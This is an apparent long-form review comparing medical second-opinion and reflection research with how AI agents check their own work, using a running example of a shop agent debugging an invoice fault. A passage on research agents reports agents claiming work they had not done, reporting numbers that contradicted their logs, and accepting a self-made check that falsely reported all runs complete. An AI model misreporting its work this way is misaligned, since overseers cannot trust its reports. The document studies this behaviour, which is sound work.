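| University of Iowa | List of diagnoses | 1 | 0 |

Whether a remedy pays off depends on how often the first answer is right. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, c the share of wrong answers that the remedy corrects, and h the share of correct answers that it overturns. The change in accuracy is then:

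Change = (1 − p) × c − p × h

Of the first answers from residents who took a second look, 41.5% were correct. On the second look, the residents corrected 16 of 436 wrong answers (3.7%) and changed 3 of 309 correct answers to wrong ones (1.0%), so accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points. At these rates, the gain would disappear if about 79% of first answers were correct, because there would be fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose.

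Mamede and colleagues cite estimates that doctors' diagnoses are wrong 10–15% of the time. At that error rate, the same second look would lower accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points. This figure is only illustrative, since doctors would probably overturn fewer correct answers in easy cases. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a doctor might accept several needless scans to find one clot in the lungs. But researchers usually choose difficult cases to leave room for improvement, as Mamede and colleagues did deliberately. This makes reconsidering look more useful than in routine work.

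By the same calculation, remedies that target likely errors are better than a general instruction to doubt every diagnosis, which could lead doctors to change any of the correct ones. A specific forcing rule applies only when its trigger is present, so it leaves most patients' diagnoses alone.

### The combined evidence

Systematic reviews report more favourable results than some of the individual trials. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) reviewed 28 studies in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and judged cognitive forcing and guided reflection the most consistently helpful. Two years later, Lambe and Kelly co-authored the student trial in which guided reflection failed.

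Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, collected 44 studies of 4,380 medical professionals. They could combine the results only for reflection, because the studies of other remedies had too many methodological problems. Guided reflection had an effect size of 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.52. This effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With the standard deviation of about 25 percentage points in the student trial by Lambe and colleagues, 0.38 corresponds to nine or ten points.

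A later review, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), found a smaller effect. It focused on tools that doctors could use while seeing patients and excluded those meant for teaching. It combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. The results varied widely until the reviewers removed three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand. The remaining studies gave an effect size of 0.20 (interval 0.10 to 0.29), or about five points assuming the same spread of scores. The reviewers consider this small but clinically important and suggest that hospitals could use such tools routinely. However, the average can hide harm if a tool helps in some situations but leads people to drop correct answers in others.

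These reviews don't settle whether specific content works better than general warnings. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that it does, because teaching people to recognize biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganize their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The 2022 review found no factor associated with larger improvements. But comparing separate studies is a weak test, because they also differ in participants, cases and scoring.

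The direct comparisons are more informative, and they favour information about specific diseases over general methods for improving reasoning. In the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of diagnoses helped and a debiasing checklist did not. Mamede and colleagues gave everyone the same practice in reflection, and only those who had studied the relevant diseases resisted the misleading case. These are only a few experiments, and their design favours disease-specific information. The researchers know which diseases will appear and can supply the right material, but a ward doctor choosing a checklist doesn't know whether it includes the patient's disease.

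The evidence that forcing a comparison helps by itself is weaker. Structured reflection requires a comparison, yet students in the trial by Lambe and colleagues often listed the correct diagnosis and rejected it. In *Think Twice*, people given instructions about evidence did not improve significantly more than people given none. A comparison probably helps when doctors already know what distinguishes the candidate diagnoses, or when someone tells them. This would also explain why residents benefited from reflection in 2010 while students did not in 2018, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may work only when people have enough background knowledge.

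### Use on hospital wards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, which present the relevant facts in a few paragraphs. A real doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and an early diagnosis can keep the doctor from looking for the decisive finding. For example, a doctor who never orders the scan has no result to enter in the row for pulmonary embolism. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that studies of how doctors think still take place mainly in experiments and simulations, and calls for new designs that work in real clinics.

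Walayat and colleagues tried a reflection tool on hospital wards for patients who still had no clear diagnosis after 24 hours. For three months, residents worked as usual and recorded 25 such patients. For the next three months, they were supposed to add the tool to their usual work, but they used it for only seven patients. After adjustment for age and sex, the diagnosis changed in 58.7% of cases with the tool and 53.1% without it, which is no evidence of a difference.

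A changed diagnosis was also a poor measure of success, because some changes only made the first diagnosis more precise, such as from "pneumonia" to "aspiration pneumonia", an infection caused by inhaling food or fluid. The study did not establish whether the tool led to more correct diagnoses.

Each use took about 20 minutes, and the residents named lack of time as the main reason for not using the tool more. Others forgot about it, thought they had no suitable patients, or said they already reflected in this way without the tool. An optional tool may therefore miss the cases where it is most needed, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis sees no reason to use it.

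## Studies of second opinions in medicine

A colleague who hasn't yet formed an opinion may see an error that the first doctor missed, but may also repeat it. Both doctors may lack the same knowledge or work from the same incomplete record, or the second may simply accept the first's conclusion.

### Referrals and requested second opinions

The most common kind of study counts how often a second doctor disagrees with the first. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) compared the referral diagnoses of 286 primary care patients with their final diagnoses at the Mayo Clinic. The two diagnoses were the same in 12% of cases. The final diagnosis was a more precise version of the referral diagnosis in 66% and distinctly different in 21%.

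Primary care doctors mostly refer the patients whose problems they can't explain, so it would be wrong to conclude that they misdiagnose a fifth of all their patients. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 26 of 173 patients (15%) had any diagnosis when they were referred, so for most of them the second doctor had no diagnosis to overturn.

Patients who ask for a second opinion themselves are also unusual, since many already have doubts. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* includes a national programme in which specialists confirmed 56.8% of diagnoses, clarified 17% and changed 14.8%. These specialists worked from the patients' existing records, so they too lacked the results of any test that nobody had ordered.

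A second opinion that changes a diagnosis may not correct it. *Second Opinions Helpful, But Value In Outcomes Not Yet Proven* quotes Hardeep Singh, who co-authored two studies of second opinions, as asking which diagnosis was the real one and whether both might be wrong. The second doctor may also have better evidence. In the internal medicine series, the median gap between the last earlier consultation and the second opinion was 97 days, long enough for a disease to become easier to recognize, so the first doctor might also have changed the diagnosis by then.

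*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* also assessed whether the changes were improvements. A specialist cancer centre confirmed the original diagnosis and treatment plan in 76 of 120 cases. In 42 cases it recommended a meaningfully different treatment with better expected results, but only 13 of these changes came from a different diagnosis. The benefits were expected rather than observed, because the study did not follow similar patients who kept their original treatment.

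### Errors that two reviewers share

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. Suppose each misses 20% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get through. If the misses are correlated, the share is larger:

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If m is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%.

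| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A second reviewer who is weaker than the first but tends to miss different faults can be more useful than one who is equally good but tends to miss the same ones. If the first reviewer missed 20% of faults and the second independently missed 40%, only 8% would get past both.

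Breast cancer screening in England gives a rough idea of how large the correlation between two readers' misses can be. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Of these women, 4,123 had a cancer that was found at screening or within the next three years. Screening detected cancer in 3,066 women the first reader had recalled and 3,226 women the second had recalled, so the readers missed about 26% and 22% of the cancers. If their misses had been independent, screening would have left about 230 cancers undetected, but it left 768. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.7.

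That figure overstates how similarly the readers judged the images. Some of the 768 tumours were probably not yet visible to any reader. In other cases, one reader may have spotted the cancer and been overruled. But an agent's reviewer can also lack the evidence needed to find an error. If the shop agent never logged the total before invoice.py ran, a reviewer who sees only the existing logs can't find the entry that would have pointed to discounts.py. AI models may also make the same errors because their training was similar.

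### Pooling independent judgements

Researchers can measure the value of a second judgement more directly when all the doctors see the same evidence and the right answer is known. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) had 115 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. They used the consensus of three experienced specialists as the right answer. The possible diagnoses were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), cancer confined to the milk ducts, and invasive cancer.

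The pathologists worked alone, and the researchers later combined their readings by computer. If two pathologists disagreed, a third reading decided the diagnosis. If all three differed, the researchers used the middle diagnosis. The table shows how often the final diagnosis was wrong under some of the strategies.

| Biopsies that receive a second opinion | Wrong final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
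| Those first read as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, with only high-volume pathologists as readers | 14.3% |

Most US laboratories that have a policy on second opinions require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. That rule made no statistically significant difference in this study, because single pathologists already misread only 3.9% of invasive cancers. Second opinions also reduced errors on biopsies where the first pathologist had not wanted one, so a laboratory that gets them only when its pathologists are unsure would miss those errors.

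The result in the last row is partly due to more accurate readers. High-volume pathologists, who read at least ten breast biopsies a week, were wrong 21.5% of the time on their own. Their errors still fell by a third with second opinions from one another.

Single pathologists misdiagnosed 52.2% of atypia biopsies, and no strategy brought the error rate below 34%. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the readers make. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult biopsies, so all of these error rates are higher than in ordinary practice.

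Majority votes also work badly when the readers differ a lot in skill. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a study in which Kurvers and colleagues (2016) combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They took either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's. Under both rules, the group beat its best member only when the members were about equally accurate.

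A calculation shows why this happens with majority votes. If three independent doctors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right in 79% of cases, so asking the best doctor alone would be better. The weaker reviewer in the earlier example was useful because one objection was enough to raise the alarm, so nobody could outvote the better reviewer.

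*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) examined groups of different sizes on an online platform where 2,069 doctors and medical students had solved 1,572 teaching cases. Each person submitted a ranked list of diagnoses without conferring. The researchers merged the lists by giving each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second one half, and so on. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

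Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. On cases from a particular specialty, pairs of doctors from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a single specialist.

Part of the gain for pairs comes from the scoring. If two doctors each name one diagnosis and disagree, pooling their answers produces a tie. A list of three diagnoses has room for both answers, but someone still has to choose from it, and the students in the trial by Lambe and colleagues often chose wrongly. Larger groups do better than individuals even without this advantage. When each person contributed one diagnosis and the group had to give a single answer, groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

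*Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticizes the study for relying on people to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses matched, which leaves room for disagreement. The study also used written cases, as do most trials of reflection and checklists, so nobody had to decide which tests to order.

### Blind and informed second readers

The pathologists and the platform's users reached their conclusions separately, but a second doctor in a hospital often knows what the first one thought. Only about half of the pathologists in the breast biopsy study said they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask for a second opinion.

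Elmore's group tested the effect of this knowledge in a randomized trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In the trial, 149 specialists in skin pathology each diagnosed 18 biopsies, then diagnosed the same biopsies again at least a year later. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, nobody told them they had seen the biopsies before. The second time, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis for a random selection of the biopsies, and it was always either more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis. For the other biopsies, the researchers said no earlier diagnosis was available.

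Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to change to a more severe one as those who saw no earlier diagnosis. For less severe diagnoses, the ratio was 1.38. The pattern was similar among participants who had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some participants gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

This experiment is the strongest direct evidence that a first opinion influences a second, because it randomized who saw an earlier diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that second opinions are less accurate overall when the doctor knows the first, because the earlier diagnosis always contradicted the participant's own. In ordinary practice, the earlier diagnosis would often be right and would sometimes help.

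It can also be reasonable for a doctor to move towards a qualified colleague's diagnosis, since that diagnosis is evidence. But anyone who then treats the two opinions as independent counts the first more than once, because it has already influenced the second. An agent makes a similar mistake when it treats its own restatements of a conclusion as further evidence for it.

Observational studies of screening suggest the same. In the English data, Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if the first decision was visible and in 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not the first decision was visible. Second readers thus seem to have copied some of the first readers' decisions to recall,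 but not their decisions against recall.

Chance is an unlikely explanation in a study of 1.1 million women, but the women were not assigned at random. Most screening centres either always or never hid the first reader's decision from the second, and the centres' readers or patients may have differed. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader could not see their decision (5.09% compared with 5.35%), and hiding the decision can hardly explain that difference.

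The first reader's experience seems to matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied 83,265 screenings in Scotland in which the second reader could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it had only 11 readers, and the records didn't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

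An earlier opinion can also narrow a doctor's thinking without making the diagnosis less accurate. Medical interns whose referral letter suggested a diagnosis considered fewer alternatives than interns whose letter did not, but they were about as accurate.

### False alarms and the rule for disagreements

A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports both for 99,013 Dutch screenings. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second readers therefore raised about 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers.

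The screening programme in that region recalled a woman if either reader was concerned. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues) compared blind and informed reading under this rule in 87,487 earlier screenings. The method alternated monthly. In follow-up work, a third reader looked back at the disagreements and decided which women to recall. In the table, sensitivity is cancers detected by screening as a share of all cancers, including those that appeared between screenings.

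| What happens when the readers disagree | Second reader | Women recalled | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the woman | Informed | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Recall the woman | Blind | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| A third reader decides | Informed | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| A third reader decides | Blind | 2.2% | 76.0% |

Readers disagree more often when they read blind. If every disagreement leads to a recall, blind reading produces more recalls and finds more cancers. If a third reader settles the disagreements, many of the extra recalls are avoided, but some of the extra cancers are missed. The third reader's decisions were made retrospectively and had no consequences for the women, and nobody tested whether the difference between 76.0% and 72.7% was statistically significant.

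English centres routinely send disagreements to a third reader or a group. Cooper and colleagues found that fewer women were recalled there when the second reader was blind (3.96% versus 4.16%), while sensitivity was practically the same (82.4% versus 82.6%). If an informed second reader agrees with a mistaken recall, the third reader never sees the case. The benefit of blind reading therefore seems to depend on the rule for handling disagreements. Blind reading mainly helped to find more cancers in the Netherlands and to avoid false alarms in England.

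The same choice arises in reviewing an agent's work. Suppose 10 of 100 conclusions are wrong, and each of two independent reviewers misses 20% of the wrong conclusions and objects to 10% of the sound ones. On average, one reviewer catches 8 errors and raises 9 false alarms. If one objection is enough to flag a conclusion, adding the second reviewer catches 1.6 more errors and raises 8.1 more false alarms. If both must object, false alarms fall to 0.9, but errors caught also fall, from 8 to 6.4. An agent that gives in too easily to objections could abandon a sound conclusion at every false alarm.

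Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled independent mammogram readings and recalled a patient if a set share of the radiologists, such as a majority, would have done so. Pooling the readings this way detected more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. However, it requires several radiologists to read every image.

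### AI support in Swedish screening

A second judgement can also come from software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

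Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which likewise found a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups.

Higher sensitivity is less valuable if the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit is a fall in cancers that appear between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the ducts, which is some evidence that the AI was not just finding harmless disease.

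The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it can't separate the effect of the AI helping with detection from the effect of it sorting cases. It also didn't compare radiologists who saw the AI's findings first with radiologists who formed their own view before seeing them.

One reason a machine might add more than another radiologist is that it makes different mistakes, which would lower the correlation between misses. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that AI and doctors made different mistakes, and that adding a single AI model to a group of doctors substantially improved the group's diagnoses. The study used only written cases, so it doesn't show that the same explanation holds for mammograms.

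## How well agents review their own work

An agent reviewing its own work has the same gaps in knowledge as when it did the work, and it has often just read its own argument. It is therefore likely to miss the errors it made. Self-review is still common because the agent has already read the files and nobody has to brief a second model. Coding agents, for example, often check their own changes before submitting them.

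### Where the work appears in the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges the same work differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In the main experiment, models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how correct each patch was. The researchers used three formats:

| Format | Where the model finds the patch |
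|---|---|
| Same turn | In the reply it is writing, which also contains the rating |
| Previous turn | In its own earlier reply, after which the user asks for a rating |
| New context | In a user's message at the start of a new conversation |

In the same-turn and previous-turn formats, the structure of the conversation implies, without stating it, that the model wrote the patch. The researchers also tested new contexts in which they told the model who had written the patch, such as the model itself or another model. These statements typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten, while implied authorship had a much larger effect. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, however, attributing the displayed answer to another model removed the bias. Stated authorship may matter more when the model sees only a one-letter answer than when it can read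 a whole patch.

Khullar and colleagues ran each patch's tests to see whether it worked, then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of the ratings. This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model reviewed its work in a new context. When it reviewed its work in the same conversation, the AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

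Ratings rose most for faulty patches. If they had risen equally for all patches, the ranking would have stayed the same and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score. In a related test with insecure patches, a model in one setting was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

The effect mostly disappeared when the patch presented as the model's own came from another model. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who tests self-review on stored examples can therefore get a misleading result.

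When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating, the bias showed no consistent change. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on clinical cases designed to mislead them and found that, in some failures, advanced models such as GPT-5 invented a mechanism to make a contradictory finding fit the wrong diagnosis. A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to do this, which may explain why more reasoning did not reliably help.

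These experiments covered single pieces of work and conversations of one or two turns. They did not include long runs or compaction, so they can't show whether the shop agent would judge its rewrite more leniently at step 200 than at step 10.

### The self-correction blind spot

In a long run, an agent also has to notice errors without anyone asking for a rating. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the planted error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model stopped writing without correcting it.

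Tsui's measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

Blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in own reply) ÷ P(right | error in user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop from 80% to 28%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. A lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors in a user's message.

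Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on polished answers. The typical example in several ordinary training sets contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two large sets written by reasoning models contained 30 to 170. Further training on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% without any training.

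Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, and most agents now use such models. But the bias that Khullar and colleagues found also occurred in reasoning models. Both results can be true because a model can readily start checking its work and still judge it too leniently.

The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors, so it does not measure how many of their own errors models could fix. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known how to correct the rest.

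### Asking for a second attempt

An early idea was to have a model criticize its answer and then write a better one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

In newer results, how well models correct their own answers depends strongly on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without feedback. In one task, the models looked for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. In another, they answered multiple-choice reasoning questions. As with the medical second looks, the table lists errors corrected separately from correct answers changed to wrong ones.

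| Model and task | First answers correct | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

On the formulas, a model can test its answer against each condition, which gives it grounds for keeping a correct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such test for the multiple-choice questions and changed more than a third of its correct answers. Across the subtasks of the reasoning benchmark, revision helped more where answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. That figure is approximate because other language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

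Finding the cause of a software fault is often more like the multiple-choice questions. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in systems that run across many machines, found that agents rarely revised their first hypothesis. It points out that there is often no easy way to check whether a piece of code is the cause. Agents sometimes gave up on testing because they tried to reproduce the whole incident instead of running small checks on parts of it. The shop agent can't easily check whether rounding causes the overcharging, but it can check whether the total is already wrong when invoice.py receives it.

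### Lenient checks in research agents

In long runs, agents usually decide for themselves what to check. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine recent agents 15 open research problems proposed by scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. The agents had no time limit, and the software could restart them up to five times to review and improve their work. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the scientists' conditions. An automated judge found that 114 failed an integrity check, often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its logs.

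The researchers read the logs of 64 runs and found lenient self-verification in 58, meaning that the agent took a limited check as evidence that a broader requirement was satisfied, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods in each of two settings, but its launch script included them in only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but the program took its list of experiments from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned experiments were missing. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

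The check failed because it came from the same faulty list as the work. Comparing the results with the original plan would have exposed the gap. A different model that read only the checker's output would probably have accepted it too, so the agent could have made this mistake without being biased towards its own work.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a worse solution instead of continuing to work on it. Fei and colleagues similarly found that research agents reported conclusions they had recognized as flawed. The counts from Lee and colleagues may be too high, because the people reading the logs knew the papers had fallen short. There were also no fully successful runs for comparison.

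In the same study, when the researchers compared each agent's work on different problems, longer runs did no better or worse on the integrity check. The association was −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.18. Harder problems may take longer, though, and the integrity check measures self-review only indirectly.

Agents do not always favour their own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents reviewed 117 papers written by agents, including their own. They differed greatly in strictness. One gave low scores to all agents' papers and another gave high scores to all, and neither singled out its own. In the same study, self-review and revision helped when agents were developing ideas and running experiments.

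### General warnings and opposite tests

A prompt that warns a model about premature closure resembles the general checklists tested on doctors. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models medical multiple-choice questions and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could decline to answer, but they picked an option for about 70% of the questions that had no correct one. A prompt urging them to abstain when uncertain reduced this to 48%. On the questions that had a correct option, the prompt lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for four models and by more for Grok 3.

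The warning helped the models more than most general reminders have helped doctors, but the models' task was easier. They only had to decline to answer, whereas a doctor or agent with a wrong hypothesis has to find a better one. The models also had no earlier answer to defend.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose tests, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the real rule is "any rising numbers". Proposing 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes" but doesn't reveal the mistake, because that triple fits both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess because the triple fits only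 the real rule.

The models played for up to 45 rounds, stating a guess and proposing a test each time. The researchers counted how many tests contradicted the current guess and how many fitted it, with a low ratio as their sign of confirmation bias. They also tried two instructions developed for people. One told the model to reverse some property of its last triple. The other asked it to find two complementary rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. These are the averages across models:

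| Models | Instruction | Found the rule | Contradicting tests per fitting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, with reasoning | None | 42% | 0.30 |
| | Reverse a property | 55% | 0.46 |
| | Find two rules | 57% | 0.65 |
| Five, without reasoning | None | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Reverse a property | 25% | 0.50 |
| | Find two rules | 13% | 0.46 |

Both instructions helped the models that reasoned. Without reasoning, models proposed relatively more contradicting tests but found fewer rules, so choosing a good test is not enough if the model can't interpret the result. In *Think Twice*, telling doctors to look for contrary evidence did not clearly help, perhaps because they were rereading a fixed set of facts. The models could collect new evidence, as agents usually can.

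The ratio is only a rough measure of good testing, because a triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, which suit an instruction to test opposites. An agent looking for a fault needs a test that can distinguish between possible causes, whether or not the test contradicts its current hypothesis.

They also trained a small Qwen3 model on answers it had written when instructed to reverse a property. After the training, it solved 60% of a set of contest mathematics problems within five retries, up from 33%. The researchers told it before every retry that its last answer was wrong, so the result suggests that the training helped it abandon a failed approach, but not that it became better at recognizing failure. A larger model showed no statistically significant gain.

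### Writing down hypotheses and beliefs

Structured reflection requires a doctor to compare diagnoses in writing. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which places similar requirements on an agent throughout a run. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and an observable prediction. After a test, it attaches the result as evidence and states a new probability. The software accepts a change only if the agent has attached evidence and certified it as sound. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

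Under these rules, an agent can't become more confident just by restating its diagnosis, the error in the earlier double-counting example. But the agent still chooses the new probability and judges the quality of its own evidence. It could attach the awkward log entry, call it inconclusive and leave its belief almost unchanged.

The researchers tried the protocol on questions about crystal structures. Some beliefs fell sharply. Belief in one hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and belief in a revised version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. However, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The paper suggests that either the high starting values were justified or the agent didn't test these hypotheses severely enough. The first explanation is plausible, because many of them probably combined earlier hypotheses that the agent had already tested. Combined hypotheses started at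 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones.

This does not show whether the protocol would help an agent that is confident too early, like the shop agent, which gave a starting probability of 0.70 after reading one file. The comparison with an ordinary agent used only three runs of each kind and measured whether the agents recorded and updated beliefs, not whether their conclusions were more accurate.

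Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *Beyond Memory*. Their agent keeps a written record of its beliefs, the evidence for them and what it still has to find out. A separate component using the same model checks each update for contradictions. The software also detects when the agent has stopped making progress and, if the cause is missing information, prompts it to look for evidence that would distinguish between the possibilities.

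In one of their tests, the agent had to find the cause of each of 103 failures in software made up of many small services. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses with each of three models.

| Version of the agent | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with its full history | 24.3 | 36.9 | 32.0 |
| Complete system | 38.8 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| System without the check for contradictions | 31.1 | 48.5 | 47.6 |
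| System without the response to stalled progress | 34.0 | 46.6 | 42.7 |

On a clinical diagnosis test, the complete system beat the ordinary agent by five to six percentage points. With Qwen3.7-Plus, replacing the specific instructions for getting unstuck with a general request to recover lowered performance on all four benchmarks in the study. This agrees with the medical evidence that specific help works better than a general reminder.

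In the software test with Qwen3.7-Plus, the complete system used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Luo and colleagues did not check whether using those tokens for several independent attempts would have helped as much. An agent can also stall without defending a hypothesis, so the gains don't show that the system makes agents less committed to their hypotheses.

### A form for self-review

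These results suggest a short form that an agent could fill in during a run. The table shows how the shop agent might use it after its first rewrite fails.

| Line of the form | Example | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Live alternatives | Rounding in invoice.py, a discount rule in discounts.py, or a wrong price in the database | Tested only within larger systems |
| What each predicts, written before the test | The total that reaches invoice.py is correct if rounding is the cause and wrong if the discount or price is | Tested with predictions supplied by researchers; inferred for the agent's own |
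| Result, copied from the tool's output | The total was already wrong before invoice.py ran | Checking records against evidence tested within a larger system; copying inferred |
| What would change the conclusion | The discount rule is now the main suspect, but a wrong total before any discount would point to the price | Inferred |

Listing alternative hypotheses is unlikely to be enough by itself, as the reflection trial by Lambe and colleagues showed with medical students. *DistDebug-Bench* recommends that an agent collect evidence separately for each hypothesis, which would stop it from focusing only on the hypothesis it favours.

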